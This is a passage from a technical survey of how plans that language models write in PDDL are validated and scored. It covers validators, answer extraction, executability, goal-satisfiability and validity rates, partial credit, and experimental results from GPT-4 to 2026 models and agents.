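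The proof shows that the program follows the definition, but a person still has to judge whether the definition captures PDDL correctly, which is easier when the definition is short. Abdulaziz and Lammich count 224 lines of code defining a valid plan in VAL, 163 in *INVAL* and 50 in Isabelle/HOL, although they call the comparison only indicative because the three support different features. They also proved some theorems as sanity checks, for example that executing a plan whose actions match the task never produces a state with undeclared objects.

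However, the verified validator supports types, negation, "or" and action costs, but no other numeric variables such as fuel, so it can't check the van's plans. For a numeric task, it is sensible to run both VAL and INVAL, and to test them on a few small boundary plans, such as one in which a van with exactly five litres takes a road that uses five litres. Both programs follow the same published definitions, so their developers could still have misread a definition in the same way.

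Many researchers write their own executor because the simulation loop is short and they can easily add a lenient verdict or a separate category for invented objects. Python users can start from Unified Planning, a library for modelling and solving planning tasks that includes a simulator. The drawback of a home-made executor is that nobody else has tested it.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) wrote an executor that checks the form of each line, the preconditions of each action, and whether the plan reaches the goal. They also reconstructed the set of possible actions for each task and replayed 1,006 known optimal plans against it, all of which reached their goals. Such a replay can reveal a missing action or a precondition that is too strict, but not one that is too loose, because a program that accepted every plan would also pass.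 Finding loose preconditions requires testing plans that should fail, such as a valid plan with one action deleted.

### How extraction changes the verdict

Suppose a model answers the van task with the correct direct plan, to load, drive straight to B and unload, but writes one of the three lines in ordinary English, such as "put the parcel in the van". The verdict depends on how the extraction program treats that line:

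| Treatment of the English line | If it is the loading | If it is the unloading |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole answer | malformed | malformed |
| Skip the line | not executable | goal not reached |
| Translate it into PDDL | valid | valid |

The model makes the same writing error in both columns, but its plan is correct. Skipping the line is the worst choice, because it makes the writing error look like a planning error and also determines which test the plan appears to fail.

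Debnath and colleagues reject the whole answer if any line is malformed. This rule is clear, but the resulting score combines writing errors with planning errors. In one experiment, they replaced the names in Blocksworld with meaningless ones, and Qwen 2.5-72B's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. Their executor counts an action as a failure if its name is not in the renamed domain. A plan with the right move under the familiar name "stack" would therefore fail, so part of the drop may come from using the wrong names.

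Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ask for a single marked block with one action per line. They take the last block if there are several, and use the list of actions to translate short English instructions where they can. After this, just 1.3% of answers were still malformed, including any plan that mentions an object that doesn't exist or has the wrong type, so a different rule for those cases would have changed little. This figure doesn't show how many answers the translation rescued.

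Translation is safe when an instruction corresponds to exactly one action. "Deliver the parcel to B" could stand for three: a load, a drive and an unload. A translator that fills these in has done part of the planning, so the validator's verdict applies to the model and the translator together. Pallagani and colleagues note that earlier studies needed people to guide the mapping from English steps to the domain's actions. Their model avoids the problem by writing actions in the domain's vocabulary, such as "unstack b4 b2".

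How an error is classified also depends on how detailed the types are. If a model swaps the parcel and the van in an unloading action, the validator catches the error during matching because their types differ, and the plan is malformed. If the model makes a similar mistake by swapping the two places in a drive action, the types still match, so the action fails in the simulation instead and the plan is not executable.

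Length limits can also cause errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cap each answer at 4,096 tokens, and other studies set similar limits. When an answer hits the limit, the plan breaks off, perhaps in the middle of an action. If the extraction program drops the incomplete line, the remaining plan may be executable but not reach the goal. This looks like a failure to plan for the goal, even though the answer was only cut short. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording which answers hit the limit.

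### Valid according to which model?

A validator checks a plan only against the PDDL files. If the direct road to B takes seven litres in the problem file, but roadworks have raised the real figure to nine, the direct plan is still valid, though the real van would arrive with one litre left. A mistake in the files can also make a validator reject a plan that would work. Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, start from a domain file under which a plan known to be valid fails, and look for changes to the file that would make the plan pass. In their setting, a failed precondition is evidence of a mistake in the domain file.

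This limitation matters more now that language models also write PDDL files. In *LAPI(S)2*, a demonstration at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues had a language model turn an English description into a domain file and a problem file. Fast Downward then found a plan, and VAL checked it against the generated files. They also tested the plan in a simulator that used the correct, human-written domain. Across seven standard domains with 20 problems each, every plan passed VAL, but only 73% ran in the simulator, with 90% running in Blocksworld and 35% in Storage, a domain about moving crates.

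These results came from the version of the system that also received feedback from the simulator. The other systems in the comparison scored zero in every domain. One of them, LLM+P, uses a language model to write the problem file but is given the correct domain file. A planner working from the correct domain file is unlikely to produce only impossible plans, so the zeros probably reflect mismatched names. Musumeci and colleagues needed a language model to translate the names in their generated files into those of the simulator, and its mistakes may have lowered the 73% as well. The experiment shows that a plan can pass VAL and fail elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence of how often the generated rules were wrong.

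The problem file can be wrong even if the domain file is right. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, point out that a generated problem can be readable and solvable, and VAL can accept a plan for it, even though the problem misstates the initial state or the goal. For example, if a model left the two litres of fuel out of the van's goal, the unchanged detour plan would become valid. Musumeci and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which 96% of generated files were correct in form but only 25% were correct in meaning.

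Rosa and colleagues check generated problems for undeclared objects, wrong numbers of arguments and wrong types, then use a separate prompt to ask the language model that wrote them to compare the PDDL with the English description. The first three checks are mechanical and can't detect a goal that is well formed but incomplete. The comparison can detect one, but it relies on a language model's judgement. A model that revises its files after an error may also make the task easier instead of correcting it, so Musumeci and colleagues instruct theirs not to change the initial state.

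A trusted reference file allows a more rigorous comparison. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021) describe D-VAL, a tool that determines whether two domain files can solve the same problems for any set of objects. D-VAL can show that a generated domain is equivalent to a human-written one, but not that either describes real vans accurately.

Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem when the model reads English and the validator uses PDDL. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the English descriptions from the PDDL files and then checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that some errors may remain. If a description left out a rule, breaking that rule would still count as a precondition violation, even though the model had never seen it.

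## Scoring many plans on both tests

A validator checks one plan at a time, so to compare models, researchers give each model the same tasks, validate all the plans and report percentages. Most report only the percentage of valid plans, often called the "success rate". In this rate, a plan that fails at its first action and a plan that delivers nine parcels out of ten count equally as failures, so some researchers also report the percentage that pass each test.

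### Three rates and four cells

Suppose a model has written one plan for each task in a set. Then

- E is the share of plans that are executable,
- G is the share that are goal-satisfiable, meaning that the goal holds at the end of the lenient trace,
- V is the share that are valid.

Of the five van plans compared earlier, three are executable, two are goal-satisfiable and one is valid, so E is 60%, G is 40% and V is 20%.

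A plan is valid exactly if it is both executable and goal-satisfiable. V is therefore the overlap of E and G, and the three rates together fix the size of every group:

| | Goal-satisfiable | Not goal-satisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable | V | E − V | E |
| Not executable | G − V | 1 − E − G + V | 1 − E |
| Total | G | 1 − G | 1 |

None of the four cells can be negative. The cell E − V gives V ≤ E, the cell G − V gives V ≤ G, and the cell 1 − E − G + V gives V ≥ E + G − 1. Together:

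max(0, E + G − 1) ≤ V ≤ min(E, G)

If E is 60% and G is 70%, V can be anything from 30% to 60%, so E and G are no substitute for V. E and G could both rise from 30% to 50% without the model writing a single valid plan. They guarantee some valid plans only when they add up to more than 100%. The bounds also provide a quick check on published results, because figures that violate them can't all describe the same set of plans.

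Most studies leave G unreported. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, for example, put each failed plan into a single category, so a plan with an impossible action counts as a precondition violation whether or not its effects would have led to the goal. That merges the two cells in the "not executable" row. Valmeekam and colleagues separated them in 2023, before the name "goal-satisfiable" existed. They re-scored GPT-4's Blocksworld plans with all preconditions ignored, and called this "precondition relaxation", after the simplified tasks that planners use to compute heuristics. They also tried ignoring deletions, so that a fact stays true once an action has made it true. With preconditions and deletions ignored, about 39% of the plans still missed the goal. Blocksworld goals require facts to be true, so ignoring deletions can only make more plans reach the goal. G, which ignores only preconditions,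 was therefore at most about 61%, while V was about 34%.

### The share of executable plans that reach the goal

V/E is the share of executable plans that reach the goal. Computing it doesn't require a lenient trace, because every executable plan has a real final state. V can be written as E × (V/E), the chance that a plan runs times the chance that a plan that runs reaches the goal.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite directly on 40 solvable tasks. Of the resulting plans, 18 ran (E = 45%) and 10 of those reached the goal (V = 25%), so V/E was 56%. Because only 18 plans ran, the 95% confidence interval for V/E extends from roughly 34% to 75%. V is also hard to compare on 40 tasks. They calculate that two prompting strategies would have to differ by at least 25 points for the difference to stay significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

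V/E can also fall when a model gets better. Imagine 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and two models that do equally well on the short ones:

| | Short plans that run | Of these, valid | Long plans that run | Of these, valid | V/E overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80 | 72 | 10 | 5 | 86% |
| Newer model | 80 | 72 | 60 | 36 | 77% |

The newer model produces six times as many executable long plans, and a larger share of them reach the goal (60% instead of 50%). Its overall V/E is lower because a larger share of its executable plans come from long tasks, where the goal is harder to reach. Comparing V/E separately for each plan length avoids this problem.

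These rates depend on how answers without a plan are counted. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, in the 2026 version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, expected 16,000 plans, but 5,479 attempts timed out, gave no output or gave output that their program couldn't read as a plan. They dropped these attempts and calculated their rates from the other 10,521. If they had counted them as failures, an overall success rate of 30% would have fallen to 20%. V/E would have stayed the same, because a missing plan adds to neither V nor E. The choice matters most when one model fails to produce a readable plan more often than another, particularly if it fails on the hardest tasks.

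### Why short plans look executable

Cutting actions off the end of an executable plan leaves it executable. A program could therefore raise E to 100% by cutting every plan just before its first impossible action, without planning any better. Short plans have an advantage even without such cutting. If each action had an independent 95% chance of being possible, 86% of three-action plans would be executable but only 36% of twenty-action plans.

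The extreme case is the empty plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues counted wrong answers of "unsolvable" as empty plans, but this hardly affected their results, because only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks gave that answer. Huang and colleagues require at least four actions, which excludes the shortest plans, but a four-action plan still counts even if the task needs twenty.

A long plan can also be executable but useless. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to score language-model plans on both executability and correctness. The researchers gave models household tasks, such as "make breakfast", in a simulated home. These tasks have no formal goal, so people judged whether each plan was correct. The researchers note that a program that only wanders around the house is highly executable but mostly not correct. Their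 own method replaced each step the model wrote with the most similar action the simulator allowed. Executability rose from 18% to 79%, while correctness fell somewhat. Much of the gain came from wording, because they counted a sensible step in free English as not executable if the simulator couldn't parse it.

### Partial credit

A common way to give partial credit is to measure how far a plan gets before its first violation. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) divide the number of actions that ran before that point by the number planned, and call the result "execution fidelity". Short plans also inflate this ratio. In the Satellite domain, where satellites turn towards targets and photograph them, Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned 23.6 actions on average and 23.1 of them ran, but it solved only 45% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a lower ratio, 34.6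 actions out of 40.1, but solved 85%. The planner Fast Downward needed 40 actions on average, so many of Sonnet 3.5's plans probably ended before reaching the goal.

Armony and colleagues compute the same fraction for each plan and average the fractions. For their overall figures, Goebel and Zips instead divide the average number of executed actions by the average number planned, which gives long plans more weight. If both actions in a two-action plan execute and none do in an eighteen-action plan, averaging the fractions gives 50%, while dividing the totals gives 10%.

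A plan whose first action is impossible scores zero on any such measure, however good the rest is. In Armony and colleagues' data, 58.3% of invalid plans failed at the first action.

Action-level scores give credit for later actions by comparing the plan with a reference plan. Armony and colleagues illustrate theirs with a small Blocksworld task. C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. An optimal plan has two actions: pick up B, then stack it on C. The model Gemma 4 26B wrote this instead:

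| Model's plan | Closest match in the reference plan | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| pick up C | right action, wrong block | 0.25 |
| stack C on A | same action, same position | 1 |
| stack B on C | same action, different position | 0.5 |
| stack A on B | different action, some of the same blocks | 0.125 |

The average is 0.47. The plan fails at once, since "pick up" works only for a block on the table and C is on A. A measure of how far the plan ran would therefore give it zero. The lenient test would pass it, because B ends up on C. (C is then also on A, and A on B, so the three blocks form a ring.)

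The only action with full credit stacks C on A, where C already was. It earns this credit because of how the reference plan is chosen. A task can have many valid plans, so Armony and colleagues have a planner produce five and use the one most similar to the model's. Here that was a four-action plan that lifts C off A, puts it back, and only then does what is needed. Choosing a similar reference plan avoids penalising a model for taking another valid route, but it can reward pointless actions.

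A good plan can score badly when it is compared with a single reference plan. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues scored each plan by the longest sequence of steps it shared, in order, with a program that a person wrote for the same task. When they compared people's programs for the same task with each other, the highest overlap was 0.489 out of 1.

Counting repairs avoids some of this. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that modifies a flawed plan until it is valid. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions. The average was 4.15 for Blocksworld and 15.04 for Logistics, about half the length of GPT-4's plans. These counts are upper limits on the smallest repair, because LPG doesn't try to change as little as possible. Armony and colleagues count the steps needed to turn a plan into the reference plan, which is three for their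 Gemma plan. This count is also an upper limit, since a smaller repair might produce a different valid plan.

Another option is to score a plan by the share of goal conditions it meets. The van's detour plan delivers the parcel but leaves one litre of fuel instead of two, so it meets one of two conditions and would score 50%. This suits goals with many independent parts, such as a round of deliveries. It works less well in Blocksworld, where putting A on B too early meets half the goal but has to be undone. The score also depends on how the modeller divides the goal into conditions, and on how many of them hold before the plan starts. If a plan isn't executable, the evaluator has to choose between counting the conditions met in the last state before the breakdown and those met at the end of the lenient trace.

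Armony and colleagues combine several measures into one score, with a length penalty that is heavier for plans shorter than an optimal one. Across all plans, this score correlates slightly better with their other measures (0.63) than validity (0.60) or executability (0.58) does. This is weak evidence for the score, because several of those measures rely on the same matching of actions to a reference plan.

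The separate measures are more useful for diagnosis. On Blocksworld tasks with three blocks, 95% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were executable and its average action credit was 0.99, but only 34% of its plans were valid. The model wrote almost only correct actions but missed the goal in most of its plans, so it was probably stopping too early.

### An experiment that measured all three rates

Huang and colleagues (the team that defined goal-satisfiability) measured E, G and V for the same models. They took Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and trained it further on 4,000 tasks in each of eight domains. The texts were in English rather than PDDL, and the plans had between 3 and 16 actions. They then tested the model, with 200 tasks per domain, in four ways:

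- In-distribution tests had new tasks from the eight training domains, with plans of the same lengths as in training.
- Long tests used the same domains but needed plans of 17 to 32 actions.
- Unseen tests used two domains that were not in the training data, the Tower of Hanoi and Storage.
- Obfuscated tests used Blocksworld and Logistics with misleading names.

On in-distribution tests, the model's V was 99.3%. On the obfuscated tests, all three rates were zero. The model ignored the new vocabulary and wrote ordinary Blocksworld actions, sometimes about objects that didn't exist. Huang and colleagues note that these action sequences would often have been executable in ordinary Blocksworld, so E was zero mostly because the model used the wrong words.

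The long tests are more informative. E was 42.3%, G was 64.5% and V was 34.8%, which gives these four groups:

| | Goal-satisfiable | Not goal-satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | 34.8% | 7.5% |
| Not executable | 29.7% | 28.0% |

Most of the failed plans contained an impossible action. Of the executable plans, 82% reached the goal. About half of the non-executable plans would have reached it if their impossible actions had worked. Plans that passed one test were somewhat more likely than average to pass the other. About 35% passed both, compared with about 27% if the tests were unrelated (42.3% × 64.5%).

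On the unseen domains, E was 20.1%, G was 63.5% and V was zero. About a fifth of the plans could be executed but did not reach the goal, almost two thirds would have reached it only if impossible actions were allowed, and about a sixth failed both tests.

Huang and colleagues also report E and V for each domain in the long tests:

| Domain | E | V | V/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 23.5% | 13.5% | 57% |
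| Logistics | 20.5% | 14.0% | 68% |
| Barman | 43.5% | 25.0% | 57% |
| Childsnack | 67.0% | 66.0% | 99% |
| Depots | 37.0% | 31.0% | 84% |
| Driverlog | 50.7% | 31.0% | 61% |
| Grippers | 76.0% | 50.5% | 66% |
| Satellite | 53.0% | 51.5% | 97% |

In Blocksworld, 47 of the 200 plans ran, and 20 of those missed the goal. In Childsnack, where the task is to make sandwiches for children with and without allergies, 134 ran, and only two missed it. So when a Childsnack plan failed, it nearly always contained an impossible action.

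This doesn't fit well with Huang and colleagues' explanation. After reading the plans, they conclude that the model handles the allergies well but often leaves out several children. A plan that leaves out a child misses the goal, but all its actions can still run. If this were the main problem, many Childsnack plans would be executable but invalid, and V/E would be much lower than 99%. The plans that left out children may also have contained impossible actions, perhaps because the model lost track of which sandwiches or trays it had used. If so, adding the missing children would not have made those plans valid.

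### Shuffled descriptions and written-out reasoning

Huang and colleagues then changed the training texts in several ways to see which rates would improve. One change, *permutation*, shuffles the order of the action descriptions, of each action's conditions and effects, and of the facts in the initial state and the goal, without changing the meaning. This is meant to keep the model from relying on a fact always being in the same position, so that it has to learn which facts matter to which actions.

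Two other changes add a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that the model writes before or between the parts of its answer. With *State CoT*, the model writes each action's preconditions before the action and its effects afterwards, naming the actual objects. For instance, it writes that it can pick up the yellow block only if that block is clear and on the table. Huang and colleagues didn't have it write the whole state each time because the texts would have become too long. With *Goal CoT*, the model repeats the goal before each action and estimates how many steps remain.

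They tested both kinds of reasoning on top of permutation, so the right comparison for them is with permutation alone:

| Training texts | Long: E | Long: G | Long: V | Unseen: E | Unseen: G | Unseen: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.3% | 64.5% | 34.8% | 20.1% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Permutation | 48.3% | 62.0% | 35.0% | 75.5% | 25.5% | 0% |
| Permutation, State CoT | 43.0% | 57.0% | 29.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
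| Permutation, Goal CoT | 18.7% | 35.0% | 12.1% | 53.4% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Permutation, both | 39.3% | 55.5% | 23.8% | 90.8% | 8.0% | 0% |

Permutation raised E by 6 points on the long tests and by 55 points on the unseen domains, but V hardly changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that permutation helps the model read descriptions of unfamiliar actions and objects.

State CoT had opposite effects on executability in the two test sets. On the unseen domains, every plan was executable but none reached the goal. On the long tests, E, G and V were all about five points lower than with permutation alone. The unseen tasks need plans of the same length as in training, so Huang and colleagues think state CoT helps the model follow an action's rules only within the plan lengths it was trained on.

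A model can score an E of 100% and a V of zero in the Tower of Hanoi because the smallest disc can always move to another peg. A plan that moves only that disc can be executed at any length but never solves the puzzle. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their model's plans looked like this, but their minimum of four actions would not exclude such a plan.

Armony and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern by changing only the prompt, with no training. In Satellite, averaged over eight models, an English prompt with one worked example gave an E of 44% and a V of 10%. When the prompt asked for the state before and after each action, E rose to 96% but V only to 17%. Writing out the state seems to help models keep actions possible much more than it helps them choose actions that lead to the goal.

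On the long tests, Goal CoT lowered G from 62% to 35%, although it might be expected to raise G because it keeps the goal in front of the model at every step. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The model has to commit to a number of steps before it has worked out the plan, and it tends to estimate numbers in the range it saw in training, which ended at 16. A model that counts down from 16 on a task that needs 25 actions will stop too early.

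Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because it would lower G but could only help E, which fell from 48.3% to 18.7%. The estimates must also have made the individual actions worse, which fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the model had too much to learn at once.

Their results include an exception to their claim that Goal CoT brought no improvement outside the training distribution. On the two unseen domains, which have 200 tasks each, the model with permutation and Goal CoT produced valid plans for 5.5% of tasks, or about 22. The plain model and the one with permutation alone produced none. The gain disappeared when they added State CoT.

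### Checking the published rates

Some of Huang and colleagues' numbers fall outside the bounds. A valid plan is always goal-satisfiable, so V can't be larger than G, but it is larger for three versions of the model on the in-distribution tests. For example, with permutation and both kinds of reasoning, V is 98.7% and G is 97.5%. On the unseen domains, E and G add up to 101% for permutation alone and 100.5% for a version with reinforcement learning and training on corrected mistakes. V is zero in both cases, meaning no plan passed both tests, so the sum should be at most 100%. The rule about short plans doesn't explain this, because it can only lower E.

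The most likely explanation is that G comes from a different set of plans. Every value of G in the paper is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be for a sample of 200 plans, but the long tests contain 1,600 tasks. If each value is based on about 200 plans, its margin of error on the long tests is about ±7 percentage points.

The averages for E don't quite agree either. The eight domain figures for the long tests average 46.4%, not 42.3%, although the averages for V are close (35.3% and 34.8%). With the domain averages, the share of plans that are executable but miss the goal rises from 7.5% to 11.1%, and V/E falls from 82% to 76%. The cells of the four-way table are therefore approximate, and differences of a few points between training methods mean little. These problems are far too small to explain the jump in E from 20% to 100% on the unseen domains.

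### Is goal-satisfiability worth reporting?

Huang and colleagues report G only in an appendix, for completeness, and argue that it is a poor fit for language models that write plans from left to right. Such a model chooses each token to be consistent with the text so far, so it puts the coherence of each step ahead of the goal. Methods like State CoT strengthen this tendency. They think that checking whether a plan reaches the goal before checking whether it can run ignores how the model produces it. They concede that favoring coherence over the goal can be seen as a limitation of left-to-right planning, because the model has no mechanism for looking ahead or working backwards from the goal.

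The concession seems more convincing than the objection. If left-to-right models tend to neglect the goal, that is a reason to measure how often they reach it. A user who needs a parcel delivered needs a plan that delivers it, however the model writes its plans. The plain model's results also don't fit the argument well, since its G was higher than its E on both the long tests and the unseen domains. But the lenient test allows many errors, so a high G is not strong evidence that the model was attending to the goal.

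G is also easy to misread when V is zero, meaning that no executable plan reaches the goal. In that case, G must be zero if all plans are executable. On the unseen domains, V was zero throughout, while G fell from 63.5% to 25.5% with permutation and then to zero with State CoT. The fall in G therefore adds nothing to what E and V already showed. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to State CoT's focus on consistent steps, which makes it look as if the model lost an ability it once had.

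G adds information about the plans that can't run. Among those, the share that reach the goal in the lenient trace is (G − V)/(1 − E). On the long tests this share was 51% for the plain model, 52% with permutation and 48% with State CoT, so neither method changed it much. With Goal CoT it was 28%. This suggests that Goal CoT left more of the plans without the actions that would have achieved the goal, as well as adding impossible actions.

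How far a goal-satisfiable plan is from a valid one depends on the domain. In the usual PDDL version of the Tower of Hanoi, each disc is "on" the disc below it, and only the bottom disc is "on" the peg. If the goal is to move the whole tower to another peg, a single impossible action that moves the bottom disc achieves the goal in the lenient trace, because the other discs are still stacked on that disc. A valid plan for a tower of five discs needs at least 31 moves.

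## Which test language-model plans fail, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

When researchers have scored prompted language models on both tests, plans have usually failed more often because of impossible actions than because of missed goals. There are clear exceptions, and the strongest results so far come from a study that reports only how many plans were valid, not which test the others failed.

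### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) summarised the early results, in which about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average across several domains. In ordinary Blocksworld, about a third were valid.

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on Blocksworld tasks after giving it one worked example. It solved 49% of tasks with three blocks, 32% with four and 23% with five. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30%, 18% and 14% with the same English prompts, but 60%, 36% and 24% when the prompts were in PDDL, so scores from this period depend heavily on the prompt.

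Bohnet and colleagues also sorted the failures into broken preconditions, missed goals and actions that don't exist in the domain. The last kind never occurred in Blocksworld. They looked most closely at Gemini 1.0 S, a small model they had trained on tasks with three to seven blocks. On test tasks with eight to twenty blocks, 34% of its plans were valid. Most of the broken preconditions came early in the plan, and the researchers suggest that unfamiliar, difficult tasks exceed the model's abilities from the start.

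This clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. Because a plan fails at its first impossible action, failures would cluster in the early steps even if every action were equally likely to be impossible. If that chance were 10%, about two thirds of the failures in forty-step plans would fall within the first ten steps.

Bohnet and colleagues also noticed that "stack" and "unstack" never failed at the same step number. They attribute this to a correlation between step numbers and actions that the model learned from its training data, but the rules of Blocksworld produce the same pattern. The hand starts empty, so in any executable plan the odd-numbered actions lift a block and the even-numbered ones put it down. The model had apparently learned to alternate correctly, and its impossible actions probably involved the wrong block, such as one with another block on top.

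Starting in late 2024, reasoning models improved on these results. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reviewed the work on OpenAI's o1-preview and similar models and describe the improvement as marked, but note that the models remained unreliable on larger and obfuscated tasks.

### Six ways of prompting four models

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues provide an unusually detailed breakdown of how prompted models fail. They wrote 50 tasks in English, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each of five domains. The domains are Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics and two new ones, LoadBalancing (assigning traffic to servers) and Hospital (assigning patients to beds). The shortest valid plans for the solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

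The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None is a reasoning model, and none was new when the study appeared in October 2026. Each model tried every task once with each of six prompting strategies, which gives 160 plans per strategy for the solvable tasks. Adding up the results for the four models gives these counts:

| Strategy | How it works | Tokens per task | Ran | Valid | Ran but missed the goal |
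|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the model writes the plan at once | 1,500 | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Chain of thought | it reasons freely, then writes the plan | 4,300 | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | it sketches 4 to 10 subgoals first | 2,900 | 76 | 72 | 4 |
| Step-Back | it lists 6 to 12 constraints first | 3,000 | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| Self-Refine | it checks its draft for wrong names and formatting | 7,100 | 69 | 55 | 14 |
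| Tree of Thoughts | it writes and scores several beginnings, then completes the best | 32,300 | 55 | 44 | 11 |

Under every strategy, 46% to 64% of plans contained an impossible action, and these plans made up 89% of all failures. Another 2.5% to 9% of plans ran but missed the goal.

Chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve helped three of the four models. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's share of valid plans from 57.5% to 77.5%, the best result in the study. Tree of Thoughts, which resembles search, used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and did worse for three models. In this method, the model scores its own partial plans, and it can give a high score to one that contains an impossible action. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences from direct prompting remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

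The mix of the two failures varied by model. With chain of thought, 32 of GPT-4o's 40 plans ran and 31 of those reached the goal (E = 80.0%, V = 77.5%). Flash-Lite's direct plans more often ran without reaching the goal (E = 45.0%, V = 25.0%), but 22 of their 30 failures still came from impossible or malformed actions.

Chain of thought changed how Flash-Lite's plans failed but didn't produce more valid ones. The number that couldn't run rose from 22 to 29, while the number that ran but missed the goal fell from eight to two. The other nine were valid. Perhaps the direct plans were too short, and longer ones gave the model more chances to write an impossible action. Flash-Lite also explains most of Plan-and-Solve's apparent advantage on the goal test. With Flash-Lite excluded, direct prompting and Plan-and-Solve each produced three plans that ran but missed the goal.

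The domain mattered at least as much. Each domain has 192 plans across all models and strategies:

| Domain | Ran | Valid | Ran but missed the goal | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 | 58 | 6 | 128 |
| Gripper | 92 | 89 | 3 | 100 |
| Logistics | 79 | 58 | 21 | 113 |
| LoadBalancing | 129 | 107 | 22 | 63 |
| Hospital | 54 | 53 | 1 | 138 |

Logistics and LoadBalancing account for 43 of the 53 plans that ran but missed the goal. In Logistics, a plan can leave one package undelivered without making any other action impossible. In Hospital, by contrast, a bed becomes dirty when a patient leaves it and must be cleaned before anyone can use it again. A plan that omits the cleaning breaks a precondition at the next admission to that bed.

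The 960 plans in this table are not independent, because they come from only 40 tasks. For example, none of the 24 combinations of model and strategy solved the hardest Blocksworld task or two of the Hospital tasks. A different choice of eight Logistics tasks could change the balance considerably.

Debnath and colleagues also attribute the drop in Qwen 2.5-72B's score when they renamed the symbols in Blocksworld to impossible and malformed actions. The share of valid plans was 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The last two scores differ by only one task out of 40, which is too little to count as a difference. In a separate comparison of four models, the same model solved only 30% of 40 Blocksworld tasks. It probably started higher in the renaming experiment because that experiment used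 only tasks that a short search had already solved.

### Agents that act one step at a time

The models in these experiments wrote whole plans without feedback. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested the same four models as agents that could call tools to read the task, check the current state, or carry out one action. A successful action returned only an acknowledgement, so an agent had to make a separate call to see the new state. The researchers ended the attempt if an agent tried an impossible action, reasoning that such an action could be dangerous in a real system.

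The comparison covers three designs. In ReAct, the model writes brief reasoning before each tool call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from malformed calls. In Critic, a separate call to the same model reviews each proposed action before the agent can carry it out.

All four models did worse as agents than when writing whole plans. The best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, scored 40.0%, compared with 77.5% for GPT-4o's best whole-plan prompt. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks under every design and accounted for 84% of the failures. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and never checked it in 58% of the attempts with at least one action, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure.

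The critic prevented few impossible actions and used up the agents' limited number of calls. The share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% with ReAct to 15% with the critic. GPT-4o-mini with the critic had an E of 30% and a V of zero, so 12 of its 40 attempts contained no impossible action, but none succeeded. An agent that spends its calls on rejected proposals can avoid impossible actions without reaching the goal, much as a very short plan can.

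Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that the environment can't be responsible for the lower scores, because an agent could read the whole task, write a complete plan as before and then carry it out. Every successful whole plan was short enough for the call limit. This reasoning holds only if the tools describe the task as precisely as the original prompts did. In one LoadBalancing task, the whole-plan prompt requires all traffic to go to a particular server, while the agents' overview calls for traffic on one server "if possible". An agent can still work out the goal, because the other server has to be switched off, but looser wording of this kind may have contributed to the drop.

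### When plans run but miss the goal

*A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) found that the more common failure in robot planning depended on the domain. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini as components of a planning system. In some versions, the model writes a plan, and the system checks it and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. The system also has to find physically possible positions and movements.

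In the Rovers domain, two robots have to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, photograph several objectives and send the results to a lander. Most of the plans that failed the PDDL check did not satisfy the goal. Some did not return the rovers to their starting positions, just as the delivery plan leaves the van at the house.

In the Packing domain, a robot places boxes on a small surface by repeating four actions: move, pick, move, place. Most failures here were impossible actions, such as trying to pick up a box before moving to it or applying an action to the wrong object. Many of these errors occurred when the prompt included geometric details, such as object sizes and positions, and the model's extended reasoning was switched off.

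Mendez-Mendez describes these patterns without giving percentages, so they show that the main type of failure can change with the domain, but not how large the change is. The prompting may also have affected which type was the main one. The prompts included a reminder that every action's preconditions must hold, and the feedback after a failed attempt listed any that were unmet. Both would tend to reduce impossible actions more than missed goals.

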